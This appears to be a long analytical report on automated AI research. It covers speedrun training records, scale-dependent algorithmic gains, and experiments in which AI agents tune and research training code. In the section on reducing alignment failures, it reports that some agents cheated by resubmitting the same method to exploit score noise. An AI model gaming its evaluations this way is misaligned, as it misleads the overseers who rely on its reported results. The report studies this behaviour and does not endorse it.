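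Most of the speed-up came from learning more per token rather than processing tokens faster. By early 2025, the model needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a factor of 13.7, while training time had fallen by a factor of 15. Tokens per second had risen by a factor of only about 1.1. Sharing Muon's calculations and upgrading PyTorch had alone raised the speed by a factor of 1.27, so changes that helped the model learn must have made each token slower to process, offsetting much of that gain.

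*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses language models to estimate the number of calculations in each record, and finds the same pattern over the whole contest. Doing fewer calculations explains nearly all the time saved, while faster software explains a speedup of only about 1.1 times. The essay adds that Karpathy's baseline software was already highly optimized, so earlier projects probably gained more from software optimization.

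### How people found the improvements

METR interviewed two contributors who had set at least 25 records between them and asked a language model to estimate the work behind every record. Both methods suggest that, since early 2025, a 1% gain has taken roughly 16 hours of work. METR found no clear rise in the work needed as the record time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Better tools and intuition may have made up for the shrinking supply of ideas. The estimates are rough, since people's memories and a language model's guesses are both poor measures of effort.

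By the language model's estimates, copied ideas took about two hours for each 1% gain, and invented ones took about eight times as long. The figure for copied ideas leaves out the original researchers' work.

The contributors describe both insight and trial and error. One contributor usually studied a trained model's weights, looked for something odd, such as a weight that had gone to zero, and formed a hypothesis about it. Record 34, which saved 0.7%, took about 20 hours of mostly failed exploration and then a few hours of tuning. Record 43, which saved 1.3%, took only five hours because it applied a one-line change from an existing paper.

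Record 58 introduced paired-head attention, which METR considers a new mechanism with no clear precedent. Its inventor started with almost no theory and tried about 30 ideas over three days. Most failed, but paired-head attention made training about 3% faster. Like SwiGLU, it came from something close to a small search over ideas a person had judged worth trying. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

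### How far to trust a gain of 1%

The contest applies its statistical test to the loss, not the time. If 100 contestants each submitted a version whose true average loss was exactly 3.28, about one would pass by luck. Contestants who try many settings and submit only the best can fall victim to the winner's curse, just as an automated search can.

This kind of luck does not build up from one record to the next, because every new entry retrains the whole model and must pass the same test. If a record passed by luck, the next contestant starts with a program that tends to miss the target and has to make up the difference. The cumulative result is therefore more reliable than the credit for any single record.

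Timing is a separate problem because machines run at different speeds. In an example from METR, a record had an official time of 86.10 seconds, but the same code took 86.74 seconds on the next contestant's machine. The contestant's new version took 86.22 seconds on that machine, so the maintainer checked the 0.52-second difference and subtracted it from the official time. Comparing 86.22 directly with 86.10 would have made a real improvement look like a slowdown. But each official time now depends on the differences measured before it, so small timing errors can accumulate, even though errors in the loss cannot.

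New rules in February 2025 also added almost four seconds to the time for record 21. The figures above use the official times without adjusting for this, so they slightly understate the later progress.

A real gain can still depend on the exact target loss of 3.28. The maintainer rejects changes fitted too closely to it, such as freezing part of the network once the loss is within about 0.001 of the target. Less extreme tuning is allowed, and a setting that saves half a second here may do nothing for another model. Fixed overhead also matters more as runs get shorter. Loading data one second faster would have shortened the first record by 0.04%, but would shorten a 77-second run by 1.3%.

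### When improvements overlap

Multiplying the records' speed-ups gives the exact total speed-up because contestants measured each change with all the earlier ones in place. Researchers cannot simply multiply gains they measured separately. Suppose two changes each cut a ten-minute run to eight minutes. Together they would cut it to 6.4 minutes if their effects were independent, but perhaps only to seven if both partly fix the same problem, such as unstable training.

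In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without well-known improvements, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, better optimizers and newer activation functions. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold saving.

Credit in the speedrun depends on the order of the records. An early change may get credit for solving a problem that several later changes could also have solved, and those later changes may then look useless. The table shows what each change added at the time, but nobody has removed them all one by one from the current program to see which still matter.

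### Transfer to larger models

Jordan concedes that some of the methods are unlikely to work at larger scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the cap on its outputs. The one test he offers is from October 2024, when he enlarged the contest's model to 1.5 billion weights, the size of the largest GPT-2. The enlarged model matched that GPT-2 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings to short passages, and cost $233. Karpathy's version had cost $576, 2.5 times as much.

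At that point, the small model trained about 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the baseline. The comparison is loose because one figure measures the time to reach a given loss and the other the cost of reaching a test score, but it suggests that most of the gain remained when the model was twelve times larger. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* also finds that the improvements helped models of both sizes, the smaller one slightly more. The contest has another track for a model with 350 million weights, where most of the progress came from transferring the small model's improvements almost all at once.

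Other projects have used the results too. Nanochat, a project for training small models cheaply, includes many improvements from the speedrun, according to Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2026). It beat the original GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training, for around $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original in 2019. Only part of that 600-fold saving comes from methods like those in the speedrun, because cheaper hardware and better data also contributed.

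These models are much smaller than the leading ones. The clearest evidence that the changes transfer to large scale is that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon. But Muon was the one early change that METR called a breakthrough, so its success is little evidence that the dozens of minor adjustments would transfer too.

### Gains that grow with scale

A fixed contest cannot show whether an improvement becomes more valuable as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues looked for such improvements by expressing each gain as a function of compute. If an old method uses compute C and a new method matches it with C/f(C), the gain is f(C). For most changes, f is roughly constant, but for a few it rises with C.

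A new design's efficiency gain grows with scale when its loss falls faster than the old design's as compute increases. Suppose halving the avoidable part of the loss takes 100 times as much compute with the old design and 50 times as much with the new one. If they start equal, the new design is twice as efficient after one halving, four times after two and eight times after three, without any further changes to either design.

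Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared LSTMs with modern transformers. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. But when they compared a modern transformer with one that lacked four of the main changes made since 2017, the gain hardly varied with scale. Those changes include activation functions such as SwiGLU, the kind of component most of the searches in this report were meant to find.

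The group's second scale-dependent change is a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into the model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and the text should grow in equal proportion, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. The two rules give similar results at small scales but increasingly different results at larger ones.

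The total gain over an LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, is about 3,360 times. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling 3.7, and the constant gains together about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, their shares are calculated on a log scale, where the two scale-dependent changes (transformers and Chinchilla scaling) account for 88% of the gain and transformers alone for 72%.

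This is a serious challenge to the idea that small changes drive most progress, but it depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights. The result is sensitive to how well the LSTM would have scaled, though the two changes keep a majority share if the difference in scaling is 25% larger or smaller. But researchers have spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, and better tuning of LSTMs could narrow the gap. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

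An automated search on small models could have identified the transformer as a large improvement, if it had been able to propose one, because the gain was already eightfold at that scale. The search would have underestimated the transformer's benefit at larger scale, but Chinchilla scaling would have looked nearly worthless. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods could even be harmful at small scale and useful at larger scale. A speedrun would reject these methods, as would any search that scores candidates on a small proxy task.

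### Estimates from 2026

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the work by Gundlach and colleagues, compares their results with the speedrun. It spreads the speedrun's gains over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, because much of the contest was catching up on research from that period. This gives an improvement of 1.6 times per year, almost the same rate as the earlier study implies for models trained with a similar amount of compute.

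The essay acknowledges that the agreement is less impressive than it looks. For 2019 to 2023, the period both studies cover, the earlier study predicts a total gain of 2.85 times, while the speedrun implies 6.8 times. The difference may come from improvements the earlier experiments missed, or from speedrun changes that work only for this small model. Including better data raises the speedrun's annual rate to about 2.2, but this figure is very uncertain because the original GPT-2's training data is poorly documented.

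The total also depends on the baseline. According to METR, one analysis found that training on fixed hardware has become 707 times faster since the original GPT-2, while another found that the cost has fallen by a factor of about 75. Both results imply that the number of calculations needed has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 per year.

Some economists have built the dependence on scale into their forecasts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that progress in algorithms has favoured large scale, but the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues don't justify that much confidence. The paper considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, automated research could suddenly produce much better algorithms, but much of the benefit would come only with larger computers.

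## AI agents that run the training experiments themselves

The speedrun's contestants change a training program, run it, and keep the change if it helps. Since 2025, researchers have given this whole routine to AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code, read the output and decide what to do next. In AlphaEvolve, a fixed procedure chooses which program to alter and when to test it, whereas an agent makes more of the decisions itself, such as whether to repeat a noisy test or give up on an idea.

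### Reproducing known records

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the first 21 speedrun records into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent starts with the program behind one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the fraction of the speed-up it recovers:

(old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record)

Record 2 cut the time from 45 minutes to 31.4, a saving of 13.6 minutes, so an agent that cut it to 38.2 minutes would save 6.8 minutes and score 50%.

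The team tested four models from early 2025. Without hints, none recovered more than 20% on average. The hints described the improvement itself, so the agent only had to implement it. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with pseudocode, and at best 46% when it also had a description and a short paper. DeepSeek-R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it introduced bugs when it attempted complicated changes.

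Errors also accumulated when o3-mini had to build on its own earlier programs. With every hint available, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. So in 2025, agents had trouble with the engineering even when they were given the idea. Tests of 2026 models have mostly used other tasks.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released a small project called autoresearch. A person writes instructions in a text file, and an agent edits the program that trains a small language model. According to the website Garry's List, the agent trains the model for exactly five minutes, checks the score, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The fixed time limit makes all changes comparable, even those that alter the model's size, but it favours changes that help the model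 learn quickly within five minutes on that particular hardware.

Karpathy tried this approach on nanochat, which he had already tuned by hand. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agents ran 700 experiments in two days. About 20 of the changes lowered the validation loss, and their gains were additive, according to Karpathy's report as relayed in gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). The gains also carried over from the 12-layer model used in the search to a 24-layer one. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

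About one in 35 tries was useful, and the useful changes gave an average speed-up of 0.6% each, roughly half the average for the later speedrun records. The result on the larger model makes it unlikely that the gain was just luck in 700 noisy comparisons.

The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions two of the agent's finds: the attention layers lacked a scaling factor, and the value embeddings had no regularization, which usually means a penalty that keeps weights small. Both are oversights with standard fixes. Karpathy later reported that a second round cut the time to 1.65 hours, after he told the agent to look for ideas in the GPT-2 speedrun. That round produced more tuning and some changes to the architecture.

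*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that agents that only adjust numbers offer little beyond older tools for hyperparameter search, which try different values for settings such as the step size without changing the program. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared nine methods on the autoresearch task, giving each 24 hours and three runs. When every method had to choose from the same fixed settings, the classical tools beat the language models. An agent that could edit the code came close to the best classical tools, but those tools reached a similar result about four times as fast.

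The main comparison used language models with 27 billion weights, so stronger ones might do better. Still, the result suggests that an agent is a poor choice for tuning a fixed list of settings. Its advantage is that it can also make changes outside that list, such as adding the missing factor in attention.

### Agents on the optimizer track

Between late 2025 and early 2026, four official speedrun records credited an AI agent alongside a person. More systematic tests of agents have used a separate track of the contest, in which the model and data are fixed and contestants change only the optimizer, its settings and the starting weights. The aim is to reach the same target loss in as few training steps as possible, however long each step takes.

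Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the AI company ran two agents on this track for two weeks in spring 2026, one using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After about 10,000 training runs, Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Staff intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or enforce the rules.

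The agents took most of their ideas from people. One component of Claude's record was Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contestant had recently submitted. Claude found it only because a restart prompted it to check the latest submissions. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline. The agents also tended to test new optimizers without retuning the step size, so they may have rejected some good ones.

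Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a larger test from August 2026, ran 18 models without internet access, most of them several times. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human submission needed 2,600. The table shows how much of that 690-step gap each model listed closed in its best run.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run (days) |
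|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

Luck explains little of these gains. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed seeds, and the average result had to beat the target by a margin that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. The ranking of models with similar results is less certain, because results varied a lot between runs and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs.

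GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap here. In the spring it had reached 2,950 steps, which would be 49% of the gap, but it had more time then and could read human submissions and build on Claude's work. The comparison isn't controlled, but it fits the other signs that borrowed ideas were important.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found the same promising ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes the differences between models to how they tested those ideas. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, or after their own bug made it fail. Stronger models repeated borderline tests, returned to rejected ideas once the rest of the program had changed, and removed components that no longer helped. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made training worse separately but improved it together.

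Many agents also worked out, without being told, that they could reduce noise by comparing versions trained from the same random seed. Such versions share most of their random variation, so comparing them reveals smaller differences for the same amount of computation. These skills let an agent learn more from each experiment than a search that only ranks scores does, but they don't supply new ideas.

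### Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports much larger gains on a different task. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

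The 52-fold speed-up in the code's running time depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns in a footnote that it is not a real-world training speed-up. In the GPT-2 speedrun, which started from efficient code, faster software helped very little.

The rise from 3 to 52 is the more informative comparison, because all the models worked on the same task. It shows that Claude became much better at speeding up this kind of code, according to Anthropic's tests of its own models. The comparison with people is less exact, because Anthropic doesn't report how much time or computing power Claude used.

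Anthropic also describes the research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem has a clear score, where 0% is the weak model's performance and 100% is that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

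### Reducing alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader set of scored problems, based on ten ways language models misbehave, such as deceiving users or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each one by training a small model for about 30 minutes.

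Each method's score combined three to five safety tests. For each test, the team calculated the percentage by which the method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It then took the geometric mean of these percentages, which penalises uneven results. For example, 40%, 40% and 5% give a geometric mean of 20%, compared with an ordinary average of 28%. A method that left any one test unimproved scored zero. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

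For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvements therefore did not come just from picking the luckiest score.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each, and the team implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

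Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison. The researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods and so benefits from luck. The experiment shows that many attempts with feedback beat a few without it, which would probably also be true if people had made all of them. It doesn't show that the agents have better ideas. Frontier laboratories may also employ stronger researchers with more time and resources.

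Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents in both groups could draw on human research through the literature review. On the problem of agreeing with users, 98% of the methods were variations on an approach published in 2023. When the team removed the literature review, the agents' score on that problem fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was a single run.

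Some agents tried to exploit the noise in the scores. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The team excluded these attempts, which show that an agent can deliberately take advantage of the winner's curse.

### Two open research questions

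Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on problems with no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its earlier data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for language model use, and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

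The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven team collaborators who answered had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents of 2025 were clearly worse, and often failed to implement a change that someone had explained.

The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned these hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the study of tabular data, the agent tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

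The agents also stopped exploring too early. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, most of the same problems appeared.

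Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have influenced the design. They have released the reviews so that others can check their judgement, along with the agent's paper and logs for the one question that is now public.

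### Why the same model succeeded and failed

Claude Opus 4.8 did well on the alignment failures and badly on the open questions, so the difference can't come from the model alone. On the alignment failures, it received a reliable score soon after each half-hour training run and could try again many times. Wrongly rejecting an idea did little harm because another agent could return to it. On the open questions, the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and one hasty rejection could determine the direction of the whole paper. Weaker models in the speedrun also rejected ideas too quickly, but they could still see from the score when something worked.

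Chen and colleagues did much of the difficult work before the scored tasks began. They chose the failures, checked the tests and kept one test hidden from the agents. In the open-ended studies, the agents had to do the equivalent work themselves, choosing suitable data and deciding how strong the evidence had to be.

The two studies also set different standards. Improving a small model's test scores is easier than writing a paper for a leading conference, and the original authors had spent months on their papers. Nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days to work on it. The agents working on alignment failures were also judged by the best of their roughly 150 methods, while those working on open questions produced one final paper per question.

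Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

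## Does a record of small gains show that search cannot replace insight?

The components that automated searches have found since 2016 have mostly brought small gains. Getting from this record to a limit on search takes several more steps, which are easier to judge when written out:

1. Automated searches have tested very large numbers of components, and the best ones brought small gains.
2. Ideas from people bring larger gains.
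3. The search spaces contained much better components.
4. The evaluators would have given those components high scores.
5. More computation would not change the outcome.
6. Therefore, testing many candidates cannot replace insight.

The record supports the first premise, with DiscoRL as a partial exception. The other four premises are false or unproven for many of the searches, so the record does not show that search cannot replace insight. That conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

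### Most human proposals fail too

Narang and colleagues wanted to know why so few proposed changes to the transformer had caught on. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, they built 51 variants in one codebase and compared them with a plain transformer of 223 million weights. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens with the same settings.

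Only 15 of the 51 variants ended with a lower loss than the plain transformer, and only eight beat it by more than 0.02. Five of those eight used gated layers such as SwiGLU. The other three had two to five times as many weights as the plain transformer, although they use only some of those weights for each token. This comparison is slightly unfair to some variants, such as those that share weights between layers, because their main benefit is saving memory.

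Poor tuning or faulty code could also have hurt the variants' performance. Narang and colleagues therefore asked the creators of 12 methods to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. The team also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and neither matched the plain transformer.

One of the 51 variants, the Evolved Transformer, was found by machine search. It tied the plain transformer at English–German translation, the task used to score candidates in that search, but did much worse at summarising (10.8 against 17.8). It therefore failed to transfer, much as most of the human proposals did.

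*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 19 mostly newer modifications, using models with 1.2 billion weights. Six beat the baseline's average on 12 standard tests by more than twice the standard deviation between baseline runs. But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5% level, luck alone would produce at least one apparent effect about 62% of the time. After the team corrected for this, two improvements remained, with leads of 0.9 and 0.7 points. One of the two, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion weights in all three attempts.

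The other, Softpick, changes attention so that it ignores tokens with below-average weight. Even its lead is uncertain, because the correction relied on a noise estimate from only three baseline runs. In a test that accounts for the small number of runs, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is 0.5%, which rises to about 10% after correcting for 19 comparisons.

However, all seven promising modifications that finished training at 3 billion weights beat the baseline at that size, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They share a single baseline run, so if that run happened to score low, all seven gains would be overstated. But the gains are several times the noise measured at the smaller size, so some of these modifications probably help a little. One of the seven is squared ReLU, which the Primer search found. It ranked fifth of 19 at the smaller size and gained 0.9 points at the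 larger one, so it did about as well as the better human ideas.

Even well-known improvements designed by people look modest when measured one at a time. Gundlach and colleagues found that activation functions and ways of encoding a token's position each reduced compute slightly, and that different step-size schedules made almost no difference. Normalization and better optimizers helped more, but each reduced compute by less than a factor of two.

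People who doubt search can reply that they mean the best human ideas, not the typical ones, but if fifty searches produced nothing comparable, that would tell us little. People invented self-attention, whose advantage grows with scale, but such turning points are rare among human ideas too. If one serious proposal in 1,000 leads to a turning point, fifty searches that are each as good as one human proposal would produce none about 95% of the time.

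This calculation depends on what counts as a proposal, and nobody has a count that is fair to both search and people. If every candidate counts, 50 searches with 10,000 candidates each make 500,000 proposals, and search looks far less productive than people. But that comparison is unfair to search, because people discard most of their ideas before anyone else hears of them.

### Whether a search can leave its search space

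A search can find only what its space contains. The search behind Lion could not have found Muon, and nearly all the architectures in the DARTS space were about equally good. Small gains from such searches are therefore better evidence about the spaces searched than about search in general.

Systems in which a language model writes code are still limited, even though a programming language can express any algorithm. People fix the formulation of the problem, the evaluator and usually the background knowledge in the prompt. Gideoni and colleagues call the open-endedness of such systems "confined". In their work on the uncertainty inequality, a human change to the formulation brought a much larger gain than any of the searches had.

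A search space can also contain an idea that the proposer will almost never suggest. If a language model would write a particular new mechanism once in a billion samples, 1,000 samples have only a one-in-a-million chance of including it. The agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun tests could write any optimizer, but none found a fundamentally new one.

A language model can also redesign the search space, as AgentNAS does for network architectures. That step then needs no human designer, but the model relied heavily on designs that people had already published. So a narrow search space is a good explanation for the small gains of most searches before 2023, but a weaker one for those of recent systems.

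Defenders of insight can use this explanation to support their own view. If the choice of search space largely decides the result, whoever chooses the space has done the important work. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) asks a similar question about Sutton's historical argument, namely within what "problem-space" general methods win. The defenders have a good argument that search has depended on insight so far, but it doesn't show that the insight must come from a person.

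### Ideas that start badly

An evaluator that rewards only immediate improvement will reject an idea that does worse at first but better later. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To get free, you must first push your fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards.

Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes with dead ends near the goal. One version of the search rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal. Another, called novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for stopping far from where earlier ones had stopped. Suppose a dead end is 10 units from the goal, and the only open route first passes a point 40 units away. The first version favours robots that stay in the dead end. Novelty search stops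 rewarding the dead end once several robots have stopped there, so robots that reach the point 40 units away can be chosen as parents for the next networks.

The table shows how many runs found a robot that reached the goal. In random selection, the scores had no connection to what the robots did.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Novelty search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
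| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 tests on average, compared with 56,000 for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing at random. But Lehman and Stanley had designed these mazes to mislead a search that rewards closeness. Novelty search also failed in most runs once robots could leave the maze, because they could always reach a new place by heading in a slightly different direction.

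These results are evidence against one kind of evaluator but not against automated search, since novelty search is also automated and uses no theory of mazes. Human judgement can still speed up novelty search. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes a version in which people chose the most promising of the robots that novelty search had found. This version solved such mazes three to four times as fast as novelty search alone.

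A similar problem has occurred in image recognition. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut photographs into square patches and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. Convolutional networks such as ResNet have a built-in assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together, but this model, the Vision Transformer, has to learn most of this from data. After training on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, it was a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size.

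With more data, the Vision Transformer overtook the ResNet. After pre-training on JFT's 303 million photographs, a large Vision Transformer reached 87.76% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large ResNet. Pre-training took 680 core-days on Google's TPUv3 chips for the transformer and 9,900 for the ResNet, although differences in training settings may explain part of the difference. An architecture search that scored candidates on ImageNet alone would have rejected the Vision Transformer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had a reason to continue because transformers for text had kept improving with scale.

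Rankings can also reverse over a much smaller range. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how often to repeat a limited amount of training text. With 35 million weights, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24, but with 80 million weights, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139. Measuring the small model more carefully would not have predicted this reversal, because it depends on how each option's loss changes with model size.

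### What 1,000 trials cost

The table compares the cost of 1,000 trials at four scales, assuming one processor costs $2 per hour. A speedrun trial takes 90 seconds on eight processors. Zhao, Lu and colleagues report the times for the next two rows, about 16 hours on eight processors and about three days on what I assume to be 16 processors. For the last row, I assume that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, costs $100 million.

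| Scale of each trial | One trial | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Speedrun | $0.40 | $400 |
| 1.2 billion weights | $256 | $256,000 |
| 3 billion weights | $2,304 | $2.3 million |
| Frontier model | $100 million | $100 billion |

Nobody could run the last search, but a company could search in stages. It could test 1,000 candidates at speedrun scale, the best 100 at 1.2 billion weights and the best ten at 3 billion, then use the winner in a frontier model it already planned to train. The tests would cost about $49,000 in total.

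Testing candidates in small trials works only if the trials pick the right ones. *DataDecide* (2025) compared models trained on 25 collections of text. The ranking at 150 million weights correctly predicted which of two collections would be better at 1 billion weights about 80% of the time.

Suppose small and large trials also rank 80% of pairs of network components the same way, and that component quality at the two sizes follows a joint normal distribution. The correlation between the two sizes is then about 0.81. The best of 1,000 candidates in small trials scores on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so it should be about 0.81 × 3.24 = 2.6 standard deviations above the mean at the larger size. Finding a candidate that good with large trials alone would take about 140 of them. If only 60% of pairs were ranked the same way in both, the correlation would be 0.31, and 1,000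 small trials would find a candidate about as good as the best from four large trials.

Predictable scaling can therefore make a large search practical, and as computing gets cheaper, the proxy can be larger and more accurate. But the step from 150 million to 1 billion weights is small compared with the step to a frontier model. The calculation also covers only candidates whose small-scale scores help predict how they perform at large scale. A search based on those scores would miss ideas like the Vision Transformer, or the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text.

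To find such ideas, a search would have to train each candidate at several sizes and score the extrapolated trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) offers some support for this approach, arguing that regular scaling appears even in tiny models if researchers tune them carefully, and that larger models are less sensitive to their settings. It also warns that extrapolation compounds small errors. For example, if the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power of compute and the estimated exponent is wrong by 0.005, a prediction for 10,000 times as much compute will be wrong by nearly 5%, which is more than many of the gains a search would be trying to detect. In the *DataDecide* experiment, none of eight extrapolation methods did better than ranking the models at one small size with the same compute.

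The choice of measure is another difficulty, because a small change in loss can accompany a large change in test scores. Zhao, Lu and colleagues found that replacing the usual attention formula with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average test score by 16 points. This is a clear exception to the claim in *Small-Scale Experiments* that, when the training data stay the same, a model's abilities depend only on its loss. Scoring small models on the tests doesn't always work either. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that models do no better than chance on some tests until they have had a lot of training compute.

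### The case for search

Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first but later holds back progress. More general methods overtake these systems as computation gets cheaper. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, and researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game dismissed it as brute force. Sutton describes similar reversals in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

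Sutton's essay supports methods that make good use of growing computation, which is different from blind trial and error. He names two, search and learning. In his examples, search looks through possible moves in a game, not designs for a neural network. Learning by gradient descent isn't blind either. People invented the general methods in his examples, so his argument is mainly about what to build into a system and less about who or what will find the next general method. It does point towards automation, though, since Sutton wants AI agents that can "discover like we can".

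The Vision Transformer fits Sutton's pattern well. In 2019, he listed convolution among the few assumptions that modern vision networks still contained. A year later, Dosovitskiy and colleagues removed most of it and, given enough data, outperformed convolutional networks. But people made that change, using a design that other people had invented for text.

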